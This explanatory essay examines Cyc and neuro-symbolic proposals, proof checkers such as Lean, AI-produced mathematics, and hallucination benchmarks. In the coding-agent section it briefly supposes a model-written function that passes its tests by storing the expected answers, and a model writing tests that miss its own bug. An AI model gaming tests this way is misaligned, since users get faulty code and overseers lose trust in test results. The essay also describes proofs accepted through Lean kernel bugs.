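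The paper proposes five couplings, which differ in what passes between the two systems:

| Purpose | The language model supplies | Cyc supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting false output | A statement | Arguments for or against it |
| Training on true text | Nothing | Common-sense statements in English |
| Translating into CycL | A rough draft | A corrected version |
| Extending inferences | Statements from a conversation | Their consequences |
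| Explaining | A claim | A chain of reasons with sources |

Cyc may be able to prove or refute a statement written in CycL, or it may be unable to do either. It could do neither for the article that ChatGPT invented for the physician, because the article's existence would contradict no rule of common sense. A hybrid that passes everything Cyc cannot refute would therefore let the invented article through. Blocking everything Cyc cannot prove would stop it, but would also block many true claims about particular people, papers and events, since Cyc's own knowledge consists mostly of general rules. Cyc can look up particular facts in outside databases, but in this case an index of medical articles would be enough to detect the invented article, without Cyc's common-sense rules.

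Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc's deductions could also be checked against human writing. If a deduction has hardly any counterpart there, that is a reason to doubt it.

For the second coupling, Cyc would reason forward from its rules to generate millions or billions of statements for training future models, supplying the common sense that people leave unwritten. A billion statements of ten tokens each would total 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B, so developers might have to repeat them or give them extra weight. Exceptions are a harder problem. Inside Cyc, a more specific rule can override "People love their children", but a model trained on the English sentence gets the rule without its exceptions. Cyc could also remove falsehoods from existing training text, though Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that it would first need to understand English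 better.

The same weakness affects most of the other couplings, because they require someone or something to translate English into CycL. The third proposal gives the first draft to the language model. As a test, GPT-3 received a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on September 25, 2022. Its translation amazed the Cyc team at first glance. It described a blue object in Paris and a date with the right day, month and year. But it joined them with this clause:

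`(touched ?object ?date)`

In the formula, the date touches the object, and nothing stands for "you". Several relations also have the wrong name or the wrong number and type of arguments.

Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such a draft more easily than it could translate the English from nothing. This is plausible for some errors, such as the one with the date, which a rule that only physical things can touch each other would catch. But if GPT-3 had written that some person touched a blue object in Paris that day, the formula would be well formed and almost certainly true. Nothing in it would show that the question was about one particular person, so Cyc would correctly answer whether anyone had touched a blue object there, instead of whether that person had.

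Lenat and Marcus also proposed a way to improve the model's draft translations from English into CycL. Cyc can already turn CycL into passable English, so it could translate the statements in its knowledge base into English, have the model translate them back, and correct the results against the originals. The knowledge base would then serve as a huge answer key, much like those that developers now use for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. However, the model would practise on Cyc's stilted sentences, while real users write with idioms and irony and leave out context.

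In the fourth coupling, Cyc takes recent statements from a conversation, infers what follows from them and passes the results to the model to put into words. If ChatGPT has just written that Romeo kills himself, Cyc could add that Romeo dies during the play. Lenat and Marcus call Cyc a potentially exponential amplifier of what the model can already express. It would also amplify mistakes, because any conclusion drawn from a false or mistranslated statement is unsupported. Cyc would then have to pick a few relevant consequences from trillions.

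The paper briefly suggests building Cyc into the language model as a "semantic feedforward layer". The model's layers pass lists of numbers to one another, and the paper does not explain how to convert these into CycL and back.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the fifth coupling, explanation, with a real case, though the claims in it came from statistics rather than a language model. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic worked with databases of patients' genomes and diseases. Correlations between mutations and diseases were extremely noisy, so Cyc looked for a causal chain that could account for each one. In one example, a mutation lies next to a gene, the gene produces a protein, and the protein could speed up a reaction. Ten steps later, something interferes with normal bone breakdown, and the patient develops early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted slightly raised levels of active vitamin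 D, which the researchers could check in the patient database.

That check is important because a program with tens of millions of rules to draw on may well find a causal explanation for a correlation that arose by chance, and a detailed wrong explanation is as plausible as an invented reference. In a chatbot, Cyc's explanation would show only that a claim has support. Users might wrongly assume that it also shows how the language model arrived at the claim.

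### What a chain of usually true steps is worth

Cyc's logic can be perfectly sound while its premises are only usually true, so ten independent steps that are each 95% reliable all hold only about 60% of the time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and at that length small differences in reliability become very large:

| Number of steps | Each holds 95% of the time | Each holds 99% | Each holds 99.9% |
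|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Real steps are not independent, so the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if all ten always fail together. Some steps never fail because they are true by definition, such as the step that a daughter is a child. The conclusion can also be true even if a step fails. For example, a parent who feels little love for a daughter may still smile.

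So the 60% figure shows only that a valid derivation doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, not how often Cyc is right. As Lenat and Marcus describe it, Cyc ranks arguments by rules such as specificity and does not assign a probability to the top-ranked one. To find out whether an argument is closer to 60% or 99% likely to be right, a user has to read the trace and judge the premises. That is feasible for the smiling parent example but much harder for a hundred steps of biochemistry.

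A true rule also doesn't help if Cyc lacks the other rules it needs. Davis, a specialist in common-sense reasoning, expects nearly all of Cyc's statements to be true because people wrote them by hand, though he suspects that some of the symbols may have slightly different meanings in different places. Nobody knows how much of common sense the statements cover, and there is no list of all common-sense knowledge to measure them against. Davis points out that even with the necessary rules, Cyc may lack a strong enough method of inference, take too long, or select an invalid answer.

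### The case for Cyc and the missing evidence

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) promotes Cyc for its transparent reasoning, its expressive language and knowledge that customers can reuse. Those are real advantages wherever someone has to audit an answer. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for finding patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to give its reasons for selecting each patient. Davis thinks Cyc's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had kept paying for 30 years, but he adds that this is hard to interpret without knowing what they used Cyc for.

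In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Several organisations had evaluated it privately, but the results were never published. When Lenat and Marcus proposed Cyc as a remedy for language models in 2023, their paper gave no benchmark results either.

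Cycorp released only parts of Cyc. The last public version that Davis and Marcus describe, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, most of which simply placed things in categories. Researchers who tried a larger, licensed version found more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them almost empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. They also found this version hard to learn and to connect to other systems.

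According to Davis, by 2016 the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and researchers who needed knowledge about the world used Wikipedia or simpler databases instead. To find out whether they were wrong to do so, he suggested that four or five outside experts each spend several months testing what Cyc could infer, with help from its developers. He also asked Cycorp to publish a substantial set of examples that Cyc could handle, with variants to show why it did not go wrong.

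Stephen Wolfram had a similar experience. He hoped for years to connect Cyc to his company's Wolfram|Alpha, which answers questions by calculating from curated data. One use he had in mind was word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with 7 and 3 fall down a drain. Wolfram|Alpha could do the subtraction but lacked the common sense to set it up. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access several times, but it never came. Lenat eventually told him he worried Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus".

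Wolfram still calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment". He suspects that language models could now generate many of the statements people wrote for it, and he takes this as a strong sign that common sense does not fundamentally require structured logic. He concedes that a model may be far less efficient than a symbolic system and perhaps less reliable. ChatGPT's mistake about Romeo illustrates the reliability problem, since it showed that a model that can generate a true statement may still fail to apply it.

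Other critics doubted that the project could succeed. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland called Lenat's solutions to several basic problems "disappointingly weak". These problems included how to represent causes, how to reason from inconsistent beliefs, and how to work out what an event leaves unchanged. Lenat had predicted human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the 21st century.

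Liu judges Cyc against that ambition and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essay, reports that Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading and running its own experiments once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. Liu concludes that this breakthrough never came. The hybrid would not need it, because a system could usefully check a chatbot's statements without being able to learn like a person. But Lenat and Marcus wanted language models to translate ordinary English into CycL, and the difficulty of that translation had also held back Cyc's plan to learn by reading.

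### Who built the hybrid

Cycorp does not appear to have published a test of Cyc joined to a language model since 2023. On its website, Cycorp presents its team as one that will "bring Machine Reasoning to the world". The closest successor to the proposal uses a different reasoner. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, describe the pairing of Cyc and a language model as "purely an idea for the future". They argue for s(CASP), an open-source system that also reasons from default-true rules but has only a few mechanisms where Cyc has over 1,100 reasoners. Two of its rules might be:

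`flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).`
`ab(X) :- penguin(X).`

The first rule means that X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is abnormal. The second makes penguins abnormal. If a user asks whether Tweety the bird flies, the program starts from that goal and works backwards. It checks that Tweety is on record as a bird and that there is no evidence that Tweety is a penguin. The chain of steps that reaches the answer is also the explanation for it. Other systems of this type first write out each rule for every individual it might apply to, which becomes unmanageable with a large body of knowledge.

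Tudor and colleagues go through the 16 capabilities on Lenat and Marcus's list and add two more, detecting inconsistencies with general constraints and considering alternative possible worlds. For most of these, they show how to write the capability in s(CASP) or point to an existing application. This is good evidence that s(CASP) is expressive enough, but it does not measure how often a system built with the language answers correctly.

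Members of the group have built chatbots in which a language model turns the user's sentence into logical facts, s(CASP) reasons about them, and the language model puts the result into words. In a conversation about *Titanic*, for example, a chatbot can suggest talking about *Catch Me If You Can* next, because a rule links films that share an actor and Leonardo DiCaprio appears in both. Anyone can inspect that rule and check the two facts.

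But the language model also helps write some of the knowledge. It supplied the statement that a Batman film is relevant to *Titanic* because in each a hero sacrifices himself for others. That is harmless in small talk about films. In a medical system, a plausible but false statement could enter the knowledge base in the same way, and the reasoner would draw logically valid conclusions from it.

s(CASP) is simpler than Cyc, but it also has yet to be used with a knowledge base as large as Cyc's. Cyc's developers added specialised reasoners because general inference was too slow at that scale. Tudor and colleagues describe narrower applications, including advice on chronic heart failure, checks of avionics requirements and household tasks in a simulated home.

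In July 2025, a group that included Gopal Gupta, who works on s(CASP), and Michael Witbrock, a former Cycorp researcher, published *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a proposal to try again on a larger scale. Like Cyc, the resource would be a broad store of knowledge for many uses. The group argues that AI still lacks one that is both verifiable and widely available. Cyc was never widely available, so forty years of work on it have left other researchers with little to build on.

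## Tools and proof checkers joined to language models

Developers did join language models to outside programs, but mostly to search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers, not to a store of common sense like Cyc's. Each combination runs as a loop. The model proposes something, the outside program responds, and the model uses the response to answer or try again. The programs differ in how much of the answer they check:

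| Combination | What the model proposes | What the outside program does | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A search query, then an answer | Finds documents and adds them to the prompt | Whether the documents are true and support the answer |
| Calculation | A sum or a short program | Works out the result | Whether it was the right sum |
| Code with tests | A change to a program | Runs the tests and reports failures | Cases that have no test |
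| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Accepts or rejects each step | Whether the statement means what the user intended |

### Searching for documents

In retrieval, a program searches the web or a private collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model can then copy a birthday from a page instead of guessing it. Having the text in the prompt also helps when a model has learned a fact but fails to use it, as it did with Hu and colleagues' pairs of similar scientists.

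In 2023, Google's Bard offered, after answering, to run a Google search that might correct what it had written. Lenat and Marcus counted this as a version of their proposal to have a second system reject a chatbot's false statements, but they noted that Bard still made things up. A search engine finds pages on a topic but does not judge whether they support a particular sentence. The language model usually has to do that, and it can misreport a source. One model's summary, for example, said that a company had beaten a revenue forecast that it had missed.

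The source may also be wrong. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A program that checked only whether each cited article exists would have accepted these papers. Checking for retractions would catch them but would miss a mistaken paper that nobody has retracted.

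### Running code

A language model produces the digits of a sum the same way it produces any other text, whereas a computer running code calculates them. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote that 4323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3. If it had instead written the code `4323 % 3`, which computes that remainder, and a computer had run it, the result would have been 0.

Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could pass its conclusions to a language model, and they described the extension that let ChatGPT use Wolfram|Alpha as "somewhat in this spirit". In that extension, the language model sets up the sum in a word problem, a job Stephen Wolfram had once wanted Cyc to do. If the model picks the wrong numbers, Wolfram|Alpha does the sum correctly, but the answer to the problem is still wrong.

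In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model edits a file, a program runs the tests, and any error message goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The agent repeats this loop many times. Suppose a user wants a function that recognises leap years, and the model writes one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but fails a test for 1900, which was not a leap year. The model can use that failure to look for the missing rule about centuries.

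If nobody tests a year like 1900, the mistake stays in the program. Having the model write the tests may not help, because a model that left the rule for century years out of the code can leave it out of the tests too. A function could even pass by storing the answers for 2023 and 2024 instead of calculating them.

### A theorem in Lean

A test covers one case, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular program for it among mathematicians. Here is a small theorem in Lean, that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number:

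```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The top line names the theorem and states it: for any natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), there is a number k such that n + n equals 2 times k. The line below is the proof, which uses n as k and then calls `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that n + n equals 2 times n. Nobody has to trust `omega`, because Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks the proof that `omega` produces. If the proof used n + 1 instead of n, Lean would report an error.

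Users don't have to trust the language model here either. It can arrive at a proof by guesswork or by imitating a textbook, because Lean rejects any wrong step and the model can try again. But if the model leaves out the 2 and states that n + n = k for some k, Lean will accept a proof of that too, although the theorem now means only that n + n equals some number. The kernel cannot detect that the user wanted a theorem about even numbers.

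Commercial systems divide the work in the same way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom that takes problems in ordinary language. The model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians then write an accompanying explanation. The checker guarantees that the Lean proof is valid, but not that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

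### Whether the theorem is the right one

Mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example of a bad translation in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

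People would notice that mistake quickly, because no one could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Lean's website has a proof that every number above 1 has a prime factor. It defines a prime as a number larger than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. If a model left "larger than 1" out of that definition, 1 would count as a prime. Since 1 divides every number, Lean would then accept a trivial proof of the theorem.

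An expert can usually spot such mistakes in a few lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, contains over 100,000 definitions that people have checked carefully, but lacks many that current research needs. Buzzard reports that one statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib just to express the question.

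Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including the exceptional "sporadic" groups. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, and nobody can prove that an incomplete list is complete. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were so loose that it included too much.

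The kernel can also have bugs. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of numbers, that Lean accepted in July 2026 only because of such a bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report. A second, independent checker did not have the same bug. However, according to Lean (2026), Ramana Kumar, who found the original bug, showed that a proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers. Independent checkers therefore reduce the risk without removing it. Such a bug is easy to clean up after, because anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired program.

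### From AlphaGeometry to proofs in English

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in January 2024, divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the engine first applies the rules of geometry to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. The language model then suggests adding a point to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side. With that point, the engine has two smaller triangles whose sides match, so it can conclude that their angles match too.

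The researchers tested the parts separately and together on 30 olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14, and GPT-4 alone solved none. Adding suggestions from GPT-4 to the engine raised the score only to 15, while adding suggestions from a language model trained from scratch on 100 million computer-generated geometry proofs raised it to 25.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean. A neural network proposes steps, a search program explores different sequences of them, and Lean rejects the ones that fail. The network then trains on the successful proofs. To get enough problems, the developers had a language model translate about a million from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because the network could practise on any precise statement. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a mistranslation would have mattered, people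 translated the problems. AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 points, according to the company's *First Proof submissions*, and Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Neither used a proof checker during the contest, and human graders marked the answers.

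This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model needs a symbolic system to reason. The models had to find long chains of deduction on unfamiliar problems, and did so better and faster than the previous year's hybrid system. A score of 35 shows that a model can produce correct proofs, but graders were still necessary because a reader can't trust a particular proof until someone has checked it.

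Graders of research problems often have no solution to check an answer against. When OpenAI attempted the First Proof challenge problems, it passed drafts back and forth between its internal model and ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. A second language model can catch errors, but it may also accept the same wrong step as the first.

### Found first and checked afterwards

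By 2026, models were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a language model trained for general reasoning disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. In August, OpenAI released ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which put each argument into Lean only after that.

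The dates of three results announced in October follow the same order. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives them as follows:

| Result | Argument in ordinary language | Version in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | 18 October | 19 October |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how slow certain computations must be | 16 October | 17 October |
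| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force | 9 September | 16 October |

In each case the model found the argument without having to express it in Lean, and Lean established that the argument works. The dates do not show whether the model had practised with a proof checker during training, which could have improved its arguments in English too. Lean's kernel rejects any step that does not follow, so it does rule out holes in the mathematics, contrary to 爱范儿's caution that it cannot and that it checks only the syntax of the reasoning. It can still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

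OpenAI's largest release, in which only some of the proofs went through a checker, contained faulty proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI revised another 14.

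A plus sign in place of a minus sign is a plausible mistake because the page reads just as well either way. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on it, but none of the three manuscripts had Lean code. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that led to a withdrawal within a day, so the true error rate among the unchecked papers could be higher.

According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. These figures may measure different things, because the code that accompanies a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that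 had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, and a reader who assumed that the presence of code meant the whole paper had been checked would have misunderstood it.

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations are computationally hard to find. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" of the proof because it had a Lean certificate, although nobody seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies, and many of the citations are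 irrelevant or confusing.

Lenat and Marcus worried about convincing but false text. This paper, by contrast, was correct, but its prose gave an expert little reason to believe it, and confidence in it came almost entirely from the checker. The same was true in September, when 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

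### How much checking costs

Proof checkers had existed for decades, but they were too laborious for everyday use. Hales, who led the project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years. Language models have reduced this labour by translating existing proofs into Lean, which is called autoformalisation.

Formalisation by language models was unreliable until recently. In May 2026, researchers at Meta released formal versions of 26 textbooks that, according to Quanta Magazine, were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it worked. By November the agents could do it in 30 hours. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument, so it did not have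 to discover a proof. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof.

Even running the checker can be difficult at this size. Buzzard first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

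The same methods work on proofs written by people, which can also be convincing but wrong. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In November, a formal check confirmed Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He first announced the proof in 2013, and after repairs it ran to more than 500 pages. Referees judge a proof partly by whether it looks right to someone who knows the field. With a proof checker, that judgement is needed only for the statement and its definitions.

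Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. But they oppose calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, because they think rushing would more likely than not do lasting damage. One danger, which the examples above illustrate, is that AI systems could write definitions faster than people can read them, so that later theorems rest on statements nobody has checked.

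### Was Marcus right?

After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus declared "massive vindication" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026). He pointed to a central 3,167-line piece of the program, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. He wrote that this was classical symbolic AI and that it, rather than scaling, had made Claude Code better. He also counted AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neuro-symbolic, along with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, reasoning that running code means handing part of the work to symbolic AI.

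In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and point to large models' persistent problems with symbolic reasoning. They think combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising route to AI that recognises patterns and reasons robustly, particularly where users need structured knowledge and explanations.

Marcus deserves some credit for calling for such combinations when prominent researchers dismissed them. In his *Nautilus* essay, he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told European leaders that investing more in symbolic approaches would be a huge mistake. Lenat and Marcus also expected that models would need outside programs to reject their false output, and such programs are now routine in mathematics and programming.

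Marcus's opponents can reply that the dispute is about whether designers have to build symbolic reasoning into a system from the start or whether the system can learn it from experience. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning framed it this way in 2022, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. On this view, a model's use of a calculator is little evidence either way, since people use calculators too. The olympiad results of 2025 are more relevant, and they support the view that a system can learn symbolic reasoning.

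Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over decades of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had overtaken systems in which researchers encoded their own knowledge. Cyc is a clear example of the approach he warned against. AlphaProof is harder to classify because it combines learning and search on a huge scale, which Sutton would recommend, with a formal language that has fixed rules, which Marcus would recommend.

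The evidence from Claude Code is weaker than Marcus suggests. Nearly all software consists of conditions and branches, and the length of one part does not show how much it contributes. To find out, someone would have to run the same language model with a much simpler program around it, and a weaker language model inside Claude Code. AlphaGeometry's developers ran tests of this kind, so AlphaGeometry is better evidence for the value of combining a language model with other software.

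The definition of "neuro-symbolic" is also a problem. A commenter on Marcus's essay observed that chatbots have had symbolic parts almost from the start, such as filters that searched GPT-3's output for forbidden strings, and took this as an admission that neural networks alone were never enough. But if a string filter makes a system neuro-symbolic, then the chatbots that Lenat and Marcus called untrustworthy in 2023 were neuro-symbolic too, and the label cannot explain what has improved since. Belle and Marcus themselves describe the field as a "broad church", and that breadth weakens the support its successes give to any particular design.

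Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" and neuro-symbolic AI only a starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come. His advice to combine neural and symbolic systems has worked well in practice, but his explanation of why this was necessary has proved less accurate, because models trained on text have learned to do much of the reasoning he expected the symbolic part to supply.

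### How these systems differ from Cyc

Calling all of these systems hybrids obscures how little most of them resemble Cyc. They differ in where their knowledge comes from, what directs the process and what checks the result:

| System | Source of knowledge | What directs the process | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Rules that people wrote by hand | Over 1,100 reasoners written by people | Rules for weighing arguments, and a user who reads the chain |
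| AlphaGeometry | Built-in rules of geometry and training on generated proofs | A symbolic engine, with suggestions from a language model | The same engine |
| AlphaProof | Training on problems in Lean | A neural network guiding a search | Lean |
| Coding agent | Training, plus the files it reads | A language model, inside a loop written by people | Tests and the user |
| General reasoning model with Lean | Training | The language model | Lean for the proof, people for the statement |

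In Cyc, people supplied both the knowledge and the methods for using it. In most newer systems, training supplies most of the knowledge and a neural network chooses what to try next. The symbolic part now comes at the end of the process and can be far smaller than Cyc. For example, a kernel that verifies proofs doesn't have to identify interesting theorems or promising steps.

Mathlib comes closest to Cyc's knowledge base. More than 700 people have contributed to it, and its nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code form an explicit store that other programs can reason from. It took years of careful manual work, as Cyc did, but it is open, so AI developers could build on it without asking permission. It is the strongest evidence that Lenat was right about the value of writing knowledge down precisely, at least in mathematics.

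A theorem in mathlib has no exceptions and need not be withdrawn when new information arrives, whereas nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default and allow exceptions. If a programmer put Lenat and Marcus's example of the daughter's first steps into Lean and added the missing premises, Lean would confirm that the parent's smile follows from them, but it could not confirm that people love their children, or that this parent does.

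## How often current models state falsehoods

Most questions people ask chatbots have no proof checker or test suite to verify the answers, so it matters how often the model is right by itself. Rates of false output published since 2025 range from about 1% to more than 80%, even among models of a single family. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each test counts as false and what total it divides by.

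### Hard questions, with the option to abstain

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that measures a model's factual knowledge separately from its tendency to guess. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each has one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The models answer without tools or documents, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

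A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the three main measures are

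Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The third measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to misread as how often the model's answers are wrong, but its denominator leaves out the correct answers. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

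In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the current set of questions, 68%, and a net score of 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so 22% of its answers were wrong. The other 10% were partial answers or abstentions. The model was therefore wrong on 22% of all questions, about 24% of those where it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, and about 69% of those it did not get right. The last figure, 22/(22 + 10), is its hallucination rate, which could be anywhere from 65% to 73% because the published figures are rounded.

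Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its accuracy must be much lower than Fable's. A model with accuracy A and a hallucination rate of 4% has a net score, as a fraction, of A − 0.04(1 − A). Fable was third on net score with 46, and Argon was not in the top three, so Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%.

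| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% at most | 2–4% | 50% at least | 4% | 46 at most |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Per hundred questions, Fable got about 9 more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same things, Fable was right about a third of the time on questions that Carbon did not answer. That is far better than chance when the answer could be any number or name, so these were educated guesses. But to a user, they read the same as answers the model is sure of. Whether the extra right answers are worth having depends on how much harm an error does. Fable scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about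 half the credit for a right one. The break-even penalty was far lower in the earlier comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, where the more accurate model gained only two points by guessing.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, at one point had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1% on the older set of questions. A program that abstained from every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

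The Fable results are also for a system with more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request, Anthropic's server passes it to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that these fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the whole set of benchmarks.

### A year of change

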